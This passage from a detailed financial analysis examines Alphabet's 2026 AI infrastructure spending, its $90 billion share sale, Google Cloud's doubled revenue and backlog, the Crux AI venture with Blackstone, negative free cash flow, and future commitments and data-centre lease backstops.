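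The July increase was larger and more surprising. Before the announcement, analysts had expected capex of $187.8 billion for the year, according to S&P Global (2026), while the midpoint of Alphabet's new range was $200 billion. Ashkenazi repeated that 2027 capex would be significantly higher, which suggests that the increase did not come only from faster delivery of equipment planned for 2027.

Alphabet had spent $80.6 billion in the first half of the year, so the new forecast implied another $114 billion to $124 billion in the second half. That would average about $57 billion to $62 billion a quarter, compared with $44.9 billion in the June quarter.

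On each earnings call from October 2025 to July 2026, executives justified this spending by saying that Alphabet had too little computing capacity to meet demand. Executives have an interest in attributing high spending to demand, but Alphabet's rental contracts support the claim, since it would have little reason to rent capacity if its own chips were idle. In June it agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month to rent AI chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026). That is about $2.8 billion a quarter, or 11% of Google Cloud's revenue in the June quarter. Alphabet also planned to rent more capacity from other companies in the September quarter, and accepted that this would put modest pressure on its profit margin.

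Google's own use of chips also contributes to the shortage. Pichai said in July that his first priority in allocating TPUs was Google's development of leading AI models. Google was trying to meet some of the outside demand by placing TPUs in other companies' data centres, including through a project with the investment firm Blackstone. The shortage is real, but it does not show that paying customers would have filled all the capacity Alphabet was building.

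Alphabet's shares fell by more than 2% in late trading after the July results. They were down about 4% early the next day, according to The American Bazaar's *Alphabet shares fall as AI spending increases, worrying investors* (2026). Capex was probably not the only reason, since adjusted earnings were $2.85 a share, slightly below the $2.89 that analysts expected, according to SiliconANGLE. The brokers Cantor Fitzgerald and Raymond James lowered their price targets to $420 and $400, respectively, but kept their positive ratings. In *Alphabet earnings*, Morningstar kept its estimate of the shares' value at $433, although it expected free cash flow to stay negative in the coming quarters.

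Some investors saw Alphabet's shortage as good news for its suppliers. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI computing power, rose 4% and 5% in late trading after Ashkenazi's comments about using outside capacity.

### Borrowing before the share sale

Ashkenazi told analysts that Alphabet pays for investment first from operating cash flow, then from debt and then by selling shares. Its debt had already grown substantially by the time it turned to shares. According to Ashkenazi, debt was about $16 billion one year before the July 2026 call. Long-term debt rose from $46.5 billion at the end of December 2025 to $77.5 billion at the end of March 2026 and $98.2 billion at the end of June.

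Alphabet raised this money by issuing more than $85 billion of debt in six major currencies over roughly a year, according to its announcement of the share sale (Alphabet, 2026). About $20 billion of that came between the end of March and the start of June, according to Google's *Alphabet investor presentation* (2026). Borrowing in several currencies lets a company sell bonds to more investors.

Alphabet was relying on borrowed money before its free cash flow turned negative. In the March quarter, it had $10.1 billion of free cash flow and its long-term debt rose by $31.0 billion, yet its cash and marketable securities were unchanged at $126.8 billion. Free cash flow doesn't include spending on acquisitions, stakes in other businesses or dividends, and Alphabet completed its purchases of Wiz and Intersect in March.

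### The June share sale

On 1 June 2026 Alphabet announced that it would sell $80 billion of shares. Strong demand let it increase the total to $84.75 billion when it set prices the next day (Alphabet, 2026). The banks managing the sale then used their options to buy more shares, which took the total to $90 billion, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings*.

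| Part of the sale ($bn) | Announced | Priced | After the banks' options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares sold to the public | 15 | 18 | 20.7 |
| Convertible preferred shares sold to the public | 15 | 16.75 | 19.3 |
| Ordinary shares sold to Berkshire Hathaway | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ordinary shares to sell gradually at market prices | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 84.75 | 90 |

All three totals include $40 billion that Alphabet had not yet raised. It had permission to raise this money through gradual sales, which it did not expect to start until the September quarter. The rest came to about $50 billion before costs, somewhat more than Alphabet's capex in the June quarter.

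Alphabet split the ordinary shares evenly by number between Class A, which carry one vote each, and Class C, which carry none. Public investors paid $355.20 for a Class A share and $351.80 for a Class C share. Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company Warren Buffett ran for decades, had been building a stake in Alphabet since the September 2025 quarter. It paid $351.81 and $348.20, a discount of about 1% that saved it roughly $100 million. In return, Alphabet could announce a commitment from a well-known investor before it sold shares to the public.

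Investors bought the convertible preferred shares in $50 units that pay a dividend of 6.25% a year and turn into ordinary shares in May 2029. Each unit of the Class A version becomes between 0.1126 and 0.1408 of a share, depending on Alphabet's average share price over 20 trading days shortly before conversion.

| Average Class A price before conversion | Shares received per $50 unit | Value of those shares |
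|---|---|---|
| $300 | 0.1408 | $42.24 |
| $400 | 0.1250 | $50.00 |
| $500 | 0.1126 | $56.30 |

If the share price ends below $355, holders bear the loss. If it ends between $355 and about $444, they get $50 worth of shares. Above $444, they benefit from further rises but receive fewer shares than $50 would have bought in June 2026. The dividend compensates them for giving up part of the gain. It costs Alphabet about $1.2 billion a year, payable in cash or, within limits, in shares. Alphabet also used some of the proceeds to buy capped calls, options that offset part of the dilution from conversion if its share price rises. This protection stops increasing at about $533 for Class A shares, 50% above the June sale price.

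Alphabet intended to use the money from the public sales and from Berkshire for general corporate purposes, including AI infrastructure. It planned to use about $30 billion of the gradual sales to cover tax on employees' share awards in 2026. Alphabet withholds some of the shares an employee has earned and pays the employee's tax in cash. It would now sell new shares to replace that cash. These sales matter to existing shareholders because Alphabet would keep $30 billion that it would otherwise have spent, and they would own a smaller part of the company. Morningstar's *Alphabet raises $80 billion for AI efforts*, however, called this an administrative change and argued that only the other $50 billion of the original plan mattered to investors.

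Alphabet is so large that the offerings dilute its shareholders only slightly. It sold 58.6 million ordinary shares to the public, according to Davis Polk's *Alphabet $90 Billion Equity and Equity-Linked Offerings*, and Berkshire bought about 28.6 million more for $10 billion. The preferred shares will convert into 44 million to 54 million ordinary shares. Together these add about 1.1% to the roughly 12.3 billion shares implied by Alphabet's June-quarter earnings. If Alphabet sold the remaining $40 billion at June prices, the total increase would be about 2%, which would reduce a 1% stake to about 0.98%.

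Alphabet receives cash for the new shares, so the dilution is not a 2% loss for existing shareholders. Whether they end up better off depends on the return Alphabet earns on that cash. The sale reversed the company's recent policy of buying back its own shares, on which it had spent $11.5 billion in the September 2025 quarter and $5.5 billion in the December quarter.

Alphabet did not urgently need the money. At the end of June it had $242.5 billion of cash and marketable securities, including $87.1 billion of shares in other companies. The remaining $155.4 billion was more than its planned capex for the second half of 2026. Ashkenazi said in July that Alphabet wanted to keep a strong balance sheet while it invested, and had no plans for another share sale besides the gradual one.

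## How Google Cloud's revenue doubled in the third quarter of 2026

Google Cloud's revenue rose from $15.16 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating income rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion, Xinhua reported. Its operating margin widened from 23.7% to 36.2%. Revenue was $5.9 billion, or 24%, higher than in the second quarter of 2026.

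Alphabet's total revenue rose by $25.2 billion from a year earlier, and Google Cloud accounted for $15.6 billion, or 62%, of the increase. Judging by the year-earlier figures in Alphabet's 2025 release, Google Services, which includes Search and YouTube, added about $9 billion, though it started with nearly six times Google Cloud's revenue.

Google Cloud's operating income rose by $7.5 billion and Alphabet's by $9.4 billion, which suggests that cloud supplied 80% of the increase. But in September 2025 the European Commission fined Google over its advertising technology, and the $3.5 billion charge reduced Alphabet's operating income for that quarter, making the later rise look larger. A smaller charge of $1.0 billion, for two fines under the EU's Digital Markets Act, also distorts the September 2026 figure, according to Rijo.

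| Alphabet's operating income | Rise over the year | Google Cloud's $7.5bn as a share |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | $9.4 billion | 80% |
| Without the 2025 fine | $5.9 billion | Nearly 130% |
| Without the fines in either year | $6.9 billion | About 110% |

A share above 100% means that the rest of Alphabet combined earned less than it did a year earlier. This is partly because Alphabet charges the development of its general AI models, such as Gemini, to a central account instead of to the divisions that sell them. Google Cloud's 36.2% margin therefore excludes much of the cost of developing one of its main products.

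### What customers bought

Alphabet reports Google Cloud's revenue as a single line, so any breakdown has to come from executives' descriptions. Pichai named AI infrastructure and AI solutions together as the main driver, according to a Chinese translation of the October call in 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Infrastructure here is computing power on AI chips, and solutions are ready-made products built on Gemini.

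Kurian, who runs the division, said Google Cloud Platform accounted for the "vast majority" of revenue and contributed most to growth, as Haranas (2026) reported in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. The platform rents out computing, storage, databases and AI models. If "vast majority" means at least 80%, it brought in $24.6 billion or more. All of Google Cloud had revenue of only $15.2 billion a year earlier, so the platform would have supplied at least $9.4 billion of the $15.6 billion increase, and Workspace, the office software, at most $6.2 billion.

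The contribution from sales of complete TPU systems, which customers install in their own buildings, is harder to estimate. Kurian called them "a meaningful contributor" to growth and also said that growth without them was "very, very strong". Both statements are consistent with a wide range of sales figures. Google Cloud sold no such systems in the September 2025 quarter, so for any assumed sales figure, one can calculate how fast the rest of the business grew.

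| Assumed TPU system sales in the quarter | Growth of all other cloud revenue |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 96% |
| $2 billion | 89% |
| $3 billion | 83% |
| $4 billion | 76% |

Google Cloud grew 82% in the June quarter, which included its first few TPU deliveries. If it delivered about $3 billion of TPU systems in the September quarter, the rest of the business hardly accelerated, but if it delivered $1 billion, the rest accelerated sharply. Kurian's wording fits the smaller amounts better, but he gave no figure. At a Goldman Sachs conference in September, he said that Google's business of selling AI chips was twice as large as a cloud rival's, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. That comparison is little help without the rival's sales.

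Gemini Enterprise is a package for building and running AI agents at work. Kurian said that companies already using it in the September 2025 quarter had since more than quadrupled their spending. Nearly 90% of Fortune 100 companies use the product. Neither figure shows how much Gemini Enterprise contributed to the $30.7 billion in revenue, because the first covers early adopters, who may have started with small trials, and the second counts a company with a few hundred users the same as one with 100,000.

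Security also contributed, partly through Wiz, whose sales count in the 2026 figure but not in the 2025 one. Kurian said that the growing risk of cyberattacks was increasing demand for Google's security products, and that more than 95% of Wiz's customers were adopting its AI features. He also said that 18 product lines each bring in more than $1 billion a year. This is evidence of breadth, but together those lines could account for as little as about 15% of Google Cloud's current run rate.

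Analysts' published reactions mostly addressed Google Cloud's total revenue. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors wrote that Google Cloud had done what it was supposed to do and that the problem was "everything else", Gerut reported. Dan Ives, who runs his own research firm, called the revenue figure the cloud result investors had been waiting for. Both were judging a figure that Alphabet published, and neither gave an independent estimate of how much came from TPUs, models or AI labs.

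### Thirty-two billion tokens a minute

By the October call, Google's models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through its API, 40% more than a quarter earlier. A token is a short piece of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word, and AI companies measure and price the use of their models in tokens. The rate was 7 billion a minute a year earlier, according to Alphabet, and more than 16 billion in April, according to MarketBeat (2026). It has more than quadrupled in a year, while cloud revenue has doubled.

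The gap exists partly because most of Google Cloud's revenue does not come from selling tokens. A lab that rents TPUs to train its own model pays for chips by the hour, and Google's token count does not include that work. Another reason is that token prices vary widely. Small, fast models cost a fraction of what leading ones do, customers pay more for the text a model generates than for the text they give it, and large customers negotiate discounts. AI companies have also cut prices for a given level of ability as models and chips became more efficient.

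At 32 billion tokens a minute, Google would process about 4.2 quadrillion tokens in a quarter. At an average price of $0.25 per million tokens, that would bring in about $1.1 billion, or 3% of Google Cloud's revenue. At $2 per million, it would bring in about $8.5 billion, or 28%. Both prices are hypothetical, and estimating the actual revenue from the token count would require Google's real average price.

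More tokens do not necessarily mean more useful work either. Models that reason at length and agents that repeatedly read the same files use far more tokens per task than a simple chatbot. If the price per token falls as fast as tokens per task rise, customers pay the same for each task while Google's usage figure climbs.

Kurian said that growth in Gemini's revenue is also driving sales of other cloud services. A customer that builds an agent also buys computing power for the agent's tasks, storage for its memory and a database for the information it consults. This is plausible and fits his statement that ordinary cloud services grew strongly alongside AI. It also means token use may be a better sign of future demand than of current revenue.

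A small number of customers account for much of the token use. Over the past twelve months, more than 2,600 customers used at least 100 billion tokens each. About 75 of them used at least 10 trillion each, for a combined total of roughly 750 trillion or more. The other 2,500 or so used at least 250 trillion combined, and probably far more.

### A backlog of $561 billion

Google Cloud's backlog was $561.0 billion at the end of September, up from $514 billion in June and $155 billion a year earlier. Rijo's figure of $567.7 billion, from Alphabet's 10-Q, covers the whole company, so about $7 billion belongs to other businesses.

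Alphabet expects to record slightly more than 55% of the cloud backlog as revenue within 24 months. That is at least $309 billion, or an average of $38.6 billion a quarter, about 25% more than Google Cloud's revenue in the September quarter. Existing contracts alone would therefore support some further growth, if Alphabet can deliver the services and the customers can pay.

In June, just over half of the backlog, or about $257 billion, was due within 24 months. That portion has since grown by roughly $52 billion, slightly more than the backlog as a whole, so the portion due later has stayed flat or shrunk a little. Some of this shift is due to the passage of time, because older contracts move into the 24-month window every quarter. The TPU systems that Alphabet plans to deliver in 2027 were already in that window in June. But the lack of growth in the later portion suggests that Alphabet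 signed fewer very long contracts in the September quarter than in the March quarter, when the backlog nearly doubled.

The backlog also grew more slowly than revenue between June and September. In June it equalled almost 21 quarters of sales at that quarter's rate, and in September just over 18. That is still unusually high, since the figure was about ten a year earlier.

Outsiders cannot tell how much of the backlog depends on a handful of AI labs. Kurian spoke of more than 100 significant TPU customers, but two or three of them could account for most of the backlog's value. Anthropic is almost certainly among the largest. It said in October 2025, in a statement that invest24 reproduces, that its agreement for up to one million TPUs would bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Anthropic was probably already paying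 for part of the TPU capacity in the September quarter.

Alphabet has published no dollar figure for Anthropic's share of the backlog, whereas Microsoft's investors know that OpenAI made up about 45% of Microsoft's backlog at the end of 2025. According to the same statement, Amazon is Anthropic's main training partner and cloud provider, and Anthropic uses Amazon's and Nvidia's chips as well as Google's. Anthropic can therefore place its next orders elsewhere, though it can't easily get out of contracts it has already signed.

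Meta is close to a deal with Google Cloud for computing capacity that could be worth tens of billions of dollars, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs*. The terms could still change, and the September backlog would not include the deal. Meta earns large profits from advertising, so its order would make the backlog less dependent on labs that lose money, even if it concentrated more of the total in one customer.

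### Crux AI

Alphabet's backlog includes a contract with Crux AI that has a published value of $16.8 billion, about 3% of the total. Crux AI is a joint venture between Google and the investment firm Blackstone, and Google holds a minority stake.

Crux AI buys Google's TPUs, places them in data centres and rents them to other companies. Blackstone and Google announced the venture in May 2026, and it took the name Crux and began business in September. Benjamin Treynor Sloss, a former Google executive, leads the company, according to ServerNews' *Crux AI будет строить ИИ ЦОД и продавать Google TPU всем желающим* (2026). Crux plans to offer 500 megawatts of capacity in 2027 and several gigawatts eventually.

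Campbell, in *Inside Blackstone's Bid to Rule Over AI Financing*, describes the May announcement as Blackstone's promise to spend $5 billion on 500 megawatts of TPUs. The contract with Google alone is more than three times that amount, so the $5 billion must be only the owners' share. Borrowing covers most of the rest. Ten banks agreed to provide $22 billion, according to BFM Bourse's *Blackstone et Alphabet obtiennent 22 milliards de dollars pour financer Crux AI*. By the end of November, Crux was seeking as much as $29 billion to buy more TPUs, as Faisal (2026) reported from Bloomberg in *Blackstone-Backed Crux AI Seeks to Raise Its Google TPU Loan*. The chips and Crux's customer contracts secure the loan.

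Under the arrangement, Blackstone and the banks pay the up-front cost of the data centres instead of Alphabet. But investors have good reason to look closely at such a sale. A company that owns part of its buyer has some influence over both sides of the deal, and could agree to prices or payment terms that an unrelated buyer would not get. Timing is a greater concern. Google can record revenue when the chips reach Crux, before anyone has rented them. If demand then disappoints, Google will already have reported the sale, while Crux's owners and lenders will lose money and Google's later orders will shrink.

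Accounting rules limit the effect on profit but not on revenue. For example, if Alphabet owned 20% of Crux, used the equity method for that stake, and sold it $10 billion of TPU systems that had cost $6 billion to make, Alphabet would record the full $10 billion of revenue. It would have to defer 20% of the $4 billion profit, or $0.8 billion, and recognise it gradually as Crux used up the chips. The sale would add as much to revenue growth as a sale to an unrelated company. The percentage and costs in this example are invented, since the size of the stake is not public.

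The evidence so far makes Crux look more like a real outside buyer than a way of manufacturing sales. Blackstone supplied the initial $5 billion, and the banks, which earn only interest, have reason to check that customers exist. In early December, Meta was also close to signing a five-year lease for about 375 megawatts, three-quarters of Crux's planned 2027 capacity, though this would make Crux depend heavily on a single tenant. Alphabet may also carry some of the risk through its guarantees of obligations on other companies' data centres and power equipment, but it is unclear whether any of those guarantees cover Crux.

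Crux also has to get its data centres built. In September 格隆汇's *谷歌黑石投资的CruxAI 数据中心项目延期* (2026) reported delays caused by failed projects, a shortage of infrastructure and a freeze on new data centres in Texas. Crux said later in the autumn that it was still on track for 500 megawatts in 2027. If Crux falls behind, Google could be asked to deliver its chips later, and would then record part of the $16.8 billion as revenue later.

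### Was capacity still the limit?

Alphabet's executives again said they could not meet all the demand. Pichai told analysts that the company was working hard to add capacity. He also said that developers' use of Gemini 4 Argon, a model Google had released two weeks earlier, grew 3.5 times as fast in its first week as use of Gemini 3 had, even though a shortage of computing power limited it.

Google Cloud's revenue grew 24% in three months, so it is clearly getting a lot of new capacity from somewhere. This growth is compatible with a shortage if customers take up new chips as soon as they are ready. In that case, the timing of deliveries sets the growth rate, and the 103% growth rate reflects how fast Google can install chips as much as how many its customers want. A burst of new capacity would raise growth in one quarter, and a delayed building would lower it in another, even if demand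 stayed the same.

Alphabet's plans support the claim of a shortage. It expects to rent more computing power from outside suppliers in the December quarter, although this costs more than using its own. In July it said this capacity would meet large customers' immediate needs and would be expensive at first but worthwhile over time, according to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Google's own use of TPUs still contributes to the shortage.

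### Can a 36% margin last?

Google Cloud's margin rose again, from 35.6% in the June quarter to 36.2% in the third quarter. In a note that Gerut quoted, Melissa Otto of S&P Global's Visible Alpha wrote that some investors had feared the June figure was the peak. The increase was small, though, and the profit on each additional dollar of sales has been falling for a year.

| Quarter ending | Revenue added since previous quarter | Operating income added | Share of added revenue kept as profit |
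|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $2.5 billion | $1.7 billion | Roughly 70% |
| March 2026 | $2.3 billion | $1.3 billion | Roughly 55% |
| June 2026 | $4.8 billion | $2.2 billion | Roughly 45% |
| September 2026 | $5.9 billion | $2.3 billion | Roughly 40% |

The overall margin rises only while the margin on added revenue, shown in the last column, stays above it. Another drop of the same size would bring the margin on added revenue to 36% or less, and the overall margin would stop rising. Quarterly figures vary, and a large hardware delivery or a one-off cost could explain part of the trend, but the easy gains from spreading fixed costs over more customers seem to be largely over.

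Depreciation will add to the pressure. Alphabet plans about $200 billion of capex in 2026. If half of that serves cloud customers and the assets last six to ten years on average, depreciation would rise by $2.5 billion to $4.2 billion a quarter once everything is running. If Google Cloud's revenue stayed at $30.7 billion and its other costs did not change, its margin would fall from 36% to between 23% and 28%.

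If power, staff and other running costs took 30 cents of each extra dollar of revenue, Google Cloud would need another $7.4 billion to $12.3 billion of quarterly revenue to absorb that depreciation and keep its margin. It added $5.9 billion in the September quarter, so about two more quarters of similar growth would cover the depreciation from a year's investment. On these assumptions, Google Cloud can keep its margin as long as revenue keeps growing at close to its recent pace. The margin would shrink quickly if growth stalled after the chips arrived, because the depreciation continues whether or not anyone rents them.

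The mix of sales will also change, because Alphabet expects TPU system sales to grow sharply in 2027. It told analysts in July that these sales would reduce Google Cloud's margin in the short term, even though the customer owns the chips and bears the depreciation. With more rented capacity in the December quarter and more hardware sales in 2027, a margin in the low thirties would be unsurprising even if demand stayed strong. Operating income could still rise. At a 32% margin, for example, Google Cloud would earn more than it did in the September quarter once its quarterly revenue passed $34.8 billion.

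## Where Alphabet's cash went in the third quarter of 2026

Alphabet's operations produced $42.3 billion of cash in the third quarter of 2026, and the company spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, leaving free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion. A year earlier, free cash flow was $24.5 billion. This spending rose by $27.4 billion, which accounted for most of the decline. The rest came from operating cash flow, which fell 13% even though operating income rose 30%.

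The table uses figures from Rijo to show the steps from profit to free cash flow. "Other adjustments" is the remaining amount needed to reach the reported total.

| $bn | September 2025 quarter | September 2026 quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Net income | 35.0 | 26.5 |
| Depreciation | +5.6 | +8.4 |
| Pay in the form of shares | +6.4 | +8.6 |
| Reversal of paper gains and losses on securities | −10.9 | +9.0 |
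| Changes in working capital | +3.8 | −17.4 |
| Other adjustments | +8.5 | +7.2 |
| Operating cash flow | 48.4 | 42.3 |
| Capex | −24.0 | −51.4 |
| Free cash flow | 24.5 | −9.1 |

Working capital is the money tied up in day-to-day business, such as unpaid customer bills and unsold stock, minus what the company owes to others. Excluding changes in working capital, operating cash flow rose 34%, from $44.6 billion to $59.7 billion, and exceeded capex by $8.4 billion.

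The largest part of the $17.4 billion was a $7.8 billion rise in "other assets". Companies often record advance payments to suppliers on this line, so AI purchases may be a cause. The amount customers owed Alphabet rose by $3.9 billion, income tax used $3.7 billion and inventory used $3.2 billion. Customers' advance payments brought in $2.6 billion.

Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September. The most likely reason is TPU systems awaiting delivery, since most existing orders are due in 2027. Alphabet should get that cash back, plus a profit, when customers pay. But a fast-growing hardware business has to keep building the next batch, so treating the whole $17.4 billion as temporary would be too generous.

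Analysts had forecast free cash flow of minus $2.7 billion and capex of $55.1 billion, according to 凤凰网. Free cash flow was $6.4 billion worse than forecast, even though capex was $3.7 billion lower. The shortfall came from operating cash flow. The two forecasts together imply operating cash flow of about $52.4 billion, roughly $10 billion more than Alphabet produced, though the averages may come from slightly different groups of analysts.

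### Did the Android fine cause the shortfall?

Alphabet paid the $5.2 billion European Android fine, according to Rijo's account of its 10-Q. The European Commission imposed the fine in 2018 over Google's contracts with phone makers. Alphabet charged it against profit at the time, so the payment reduced its cash in 2026 but not its profit.

It is unclear whether Alphabet paid the fine in the September quarter. If it did, free cash flow excluding the payment was minus $3.9 billion. Accrued expenses, which normally include unpaid fines, fell by only $1.2 billion in the quarter, so if Alphabet paid the fine, its other accrued expenses would have had to rise by about $4 billion. That is possible, because total accrued expenses rose by $8.1 billion a year earlier, including a $3.5 billion advertising fine that Alphabet had just recorded as an expense.

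Alphabet's free cash flow for the first nine months of 2026 was minus $4.8 billion. If Alphabet paid the fine at any time in those months, its free cash flow would have been close to zero without the fine. The fine could therefore explain the nine-month shortfall, but not all of the shortfall in the September quarter.

Alphabet has already recorded the $1.0 billion charge for breaches of the Digital Markets Act, but Google may not have to pay for years because it appealed in October.

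### Spending that has yet to reach profit

Alphabet's capital expenditure equalled 40% of its revenue in the quarter, up from 23% a year earlier. It exceeded depreciation by $43.0 billion, partly because Alphabet doesn't start depreciating a data centre or server until it is ready for use.

At the end of September, Alphabet had $145.3 billion of assets not yet in service, up from $78.6 billion nine months earlier, according to Sean (2026) in *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*. The $66.7 billion increase equals about half of the $132.0 billion Alphabet spent on capex in those months.

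If these assets last six to ten years on average, they will add $3.6 billion to $6.1 billion to quarterly depreciation once they are all running. That is 43% to 72% of the current $8.4 billion, and 9% to 15% of the quarter's operating income. The estimate excludes assets that Alphabet has yet to buy and the further cost of finishing these ones. Any land among them would lower the estimate, because companies do not depreciate land.

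Alphabet also earns nothing from unfinished assets. It has paid for much of this capacity, but customers cannot rent it yet, so cash flow for the September quarter includes the cost but not the rent that should follow.

### A paper loss of $8.7 billion

Alphabet's operating income rose by $9.4 billion from a year earlier, but its result on shareholdings worsened by $19.4 billion, from a $10.7 billion gain to an $8.7 billion loss. Tax and smaller items offset about $1.5 billion of that decline. Net income therefore fell by $8.5 billion to $26.5 billion.

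Some news reports instead give $26.2 billion, which Xinhua describes as the profit available to common stockholders. The $0.3 billion difference matches a quarter's dividend on the convertible preferred shares that Alphabet sold in June.

The loss used no cash, so Alphabet added $9.0 billion back to net income when calculating operating cash flow. That is slightly more than $8.7 billion because the cash flow line also covers debt securities.

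Outsiders disagree about which holdings fell. The analyst Luke Lango named SpaceX, while *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락* (정, 2026) attributed the loss to both SpaceX and Anthropic. SpaceX is more likely to be the main cause because its shares have a market price. Anthropic was still private in September, so a markdown would usually have required a share sale at a lower price or a serious business setback. Alphabet's shareholdings had gained $98 billion in the June quarter, so the September quarter's loss erased only about 9% of that gain.

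The paper loss explains only part of Alphabet's disappointing profit. Earnings were $2.12 a share, or $2.67 without the loss, and analysts had expected about $3.02. If their forecasts assumed no gain or loss on shareholdings, the paper loss accounts for 55 cents of the 90-cent shortfall. Operating income, which excludes gains and losses on shareholdings, was $40.6 billion, also below the forecast of $43.2 billion. That gave investors a reason besides SpaceX to sell on 29 October, when the shares fell 12.64%, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026).

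### Promises to pay later

Alphabet has also signed contracts that will use cash in later years, and has guaranteed payments that other companies owe.

| Promise at the end of September 2026 | Amount ($bn) | When Alphabet pays |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments | 924.4 | As suppliers deliver or contracts require, over several years |
| Leases signed but not started | 130.5 | After each lease starts, between 2026 and 2031, for one to 26 years |
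| Signed backstops on other companies' data-centre leases | 48.0 | Only if a tenant stops paying |
| Backstops promised but not yet signed | 27.7 | Only after signing, and only if a tenant stops paying |
| Guarantees, mainly for power equipment | 22.8 | Only if a counterparty calls on the guarantee |

Alphabet's purchase commitments rose by nearly $500 billion in the June quarter to $811 billion, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet locked in $811 billion of future spending on AI infrastructure*, and by another $113 billion in the September quarter. They cover chips, data centres, electricity, inventory and content licences.

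About $200.7 billion of the June total was due within a year, according to 金融界's *Alphabet(GOOGL.US)AI军备竞赛“押注”加速* (2026). If the proportion was the same in September, about $229 billion would be due by September 2027 and roughly $695 billion later.

Alphabet's $924.4 billion of commitments partly overlap with its future capex, although Alphabet discloses them separately and 金融界 describes them as independent of the capex budget. When a supplier delivers chips for Google's own data centres, the payment counts as capex. Chips for resale go into inventory, and electricity is a running cost. Adding the full commitments to capex forecasts would count many of the same chips twice.

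The June figures also suggest that Alphabet had some freedom to slow its spending. Its forecast implied capex of about $119 billion in the second half of 2026, or $238 billion over the twelve months after June if it kept up that pace. Commitments due in those twelve months came to $200.7 billion, and some of those were for electricity and content rather than capex. Alphabet had therefore not yet committed to all of the next year's likely capex, though it has much less freedom over the chips it has already ordered.

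Leases can make free cash flow look better. If Alphabet buys a data centre, the whole price counts as capex and reduces free cash flow. If it rents one under a finance lease, which accountants treat much like a purchase with borrowed money, most of the rent counts as debt repayment, which free cash flow excludes. Alphabet expects to use more finance leases, mainly for data centres. Rent under ordinary operating leases does reduce free cash flow, so the effect of the $130.5 billion depends on how much of it falls into each category.

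### Guaranteeing other companies' rent

A backstop is a promise to pay a tenant's rent if the tenant cannot. For example, a young AI company might want to rent a new data centre for ten years, but a bank may refuse to finance the building because it doubts that the company will last that long. If Alphabet guarantees the rent, the bank can rely on Alphabet's finances instead. The data centre gets built without any capex from Alphabet, which may also gain a chip customer if the tenant plans to use TPUs.

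If a tenant stops paying, Alphabet covers the rent and sometimes the power bill, and can then use the space itself or sublet it. It can also end some backstops early with a termination payment. The signed backstops run for up to 15 years, and the amount at risk shrinks as tenants pay their rent. Sean reports that Alphabet accounts for them as credit derivatives, so its balance sheet shows their estimated value rather than the full $48.0 billion.

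The total was only $16.9 billion at the end of 2025. Even if every tenant defaulted now, Alphabet would make the payments over years. Over ten years, for example, $48.0 billion would come to an average of $4.8 billion a year, or about 2% of Alphabet's 2026 capex. Alphabet could recover some of that by using or subletting the buildings.

However, defaults would probably happen at the same time. If demand for AI fell enough to bankrupt several tenants, Alphabet would be taking over data centres just as rents were falling and its own were becoming harder to fill. Some cloud customers might also be struggling to pay their bills.

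Alphabet has earmarked $10.0 billion of its unsigned backstops for Crux AI, its joint venture with Blackstone. These backstops would leave Alphabet with part of the risk that the venture otherwise passes to Blackstone and the banks. If Crux could not pay its rent, Alphabet might have to pay for buildings housing chips that Alphabet had already recorded as sold.

The power guarantees help energy companies order equipment that takes a long time to make, for projects that will later sell electricity to Alphabet. At the end of 2025, the most Alphabet could have had to pay under them was $5.7 billion, and it might have received certain assets if it did pay, according to the company's accounts in edgar.tools' *Commitments and Contingencies*. Those guarantees were due to expire by August 2026, so most of the current $22.8 billion must be new or extended. A guarantee and an electricity purchase contract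 can cover the same power plant, and Alphabet would not normally expect to pay both in full.

Alphabet expects to pay $1.05 trillion for goods, services and buildings under its purchase commitments and leases that have not yet started. Under its backstops and guarantees, it would have to pay at most $98.5 billion if other companies failed to meet their obligations. The $1.08 trillion total that Rijo reported already includes the $924.4 billion in purchase commitments, along with other items.

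### How Alphabet covered the gap

Alphabet raised $41.1 billion in the September quarter, more than four times the size of its negative free cash flow. It issued $28.7 billion of notes, sold $12.4 billion of shares and bought back no shares. It probably sold the shares under the $40 billion programme of gradual sales that it announced in June.

Operating cash flow was enough to cover 82% of the quarter's capex, and Alphabet raised more than twice as much from lenders as from new shares. Lango therefore overstated the change in writing that Alphabet was now paying for AI infrastructure with shareholders' money instead of its own cash. Alphabet had also set aside most of the proceeds from its gradual share sales for tax on employees' share awards. Free cash flow excludes such tax payments because companies count them as financing, although they are a large and regular cost of paying staff in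 shares.

Long-term debt reached about $125 billion at the end of September, an estimate based on applying the 479% annual increase reported by 凤凰网 to the $21.6 billion that Zacks gives for a year earlier. It also fits the June balance of $98.2 billion plus the new notes, less some repayments. At an assumed rate of 5%, interest would be $6.3 billion a year, or about 4% of operating income at the September quarter's pace. Alphabet can easily afford that, though the cost will grow if it keeps borrowing this quickly.

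Its cash reserves probably grew too, because Alphabet was raising money for future spending as well as that quarter's costs. It had $155.4 billion of cash and marketable securities at the end of June, excluding shares in other companies. Adding the $41.1 billion it raised and subtracting the $9.1 billion free cash flow deficit gives about $187 billion. Dividends, debt repayments, acquisitions and tax on share awards would reduce that, but the total would fall below the June level only if they exceeded $32 billion.

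### Is $300 billion Alphabet's forecast for 2027?

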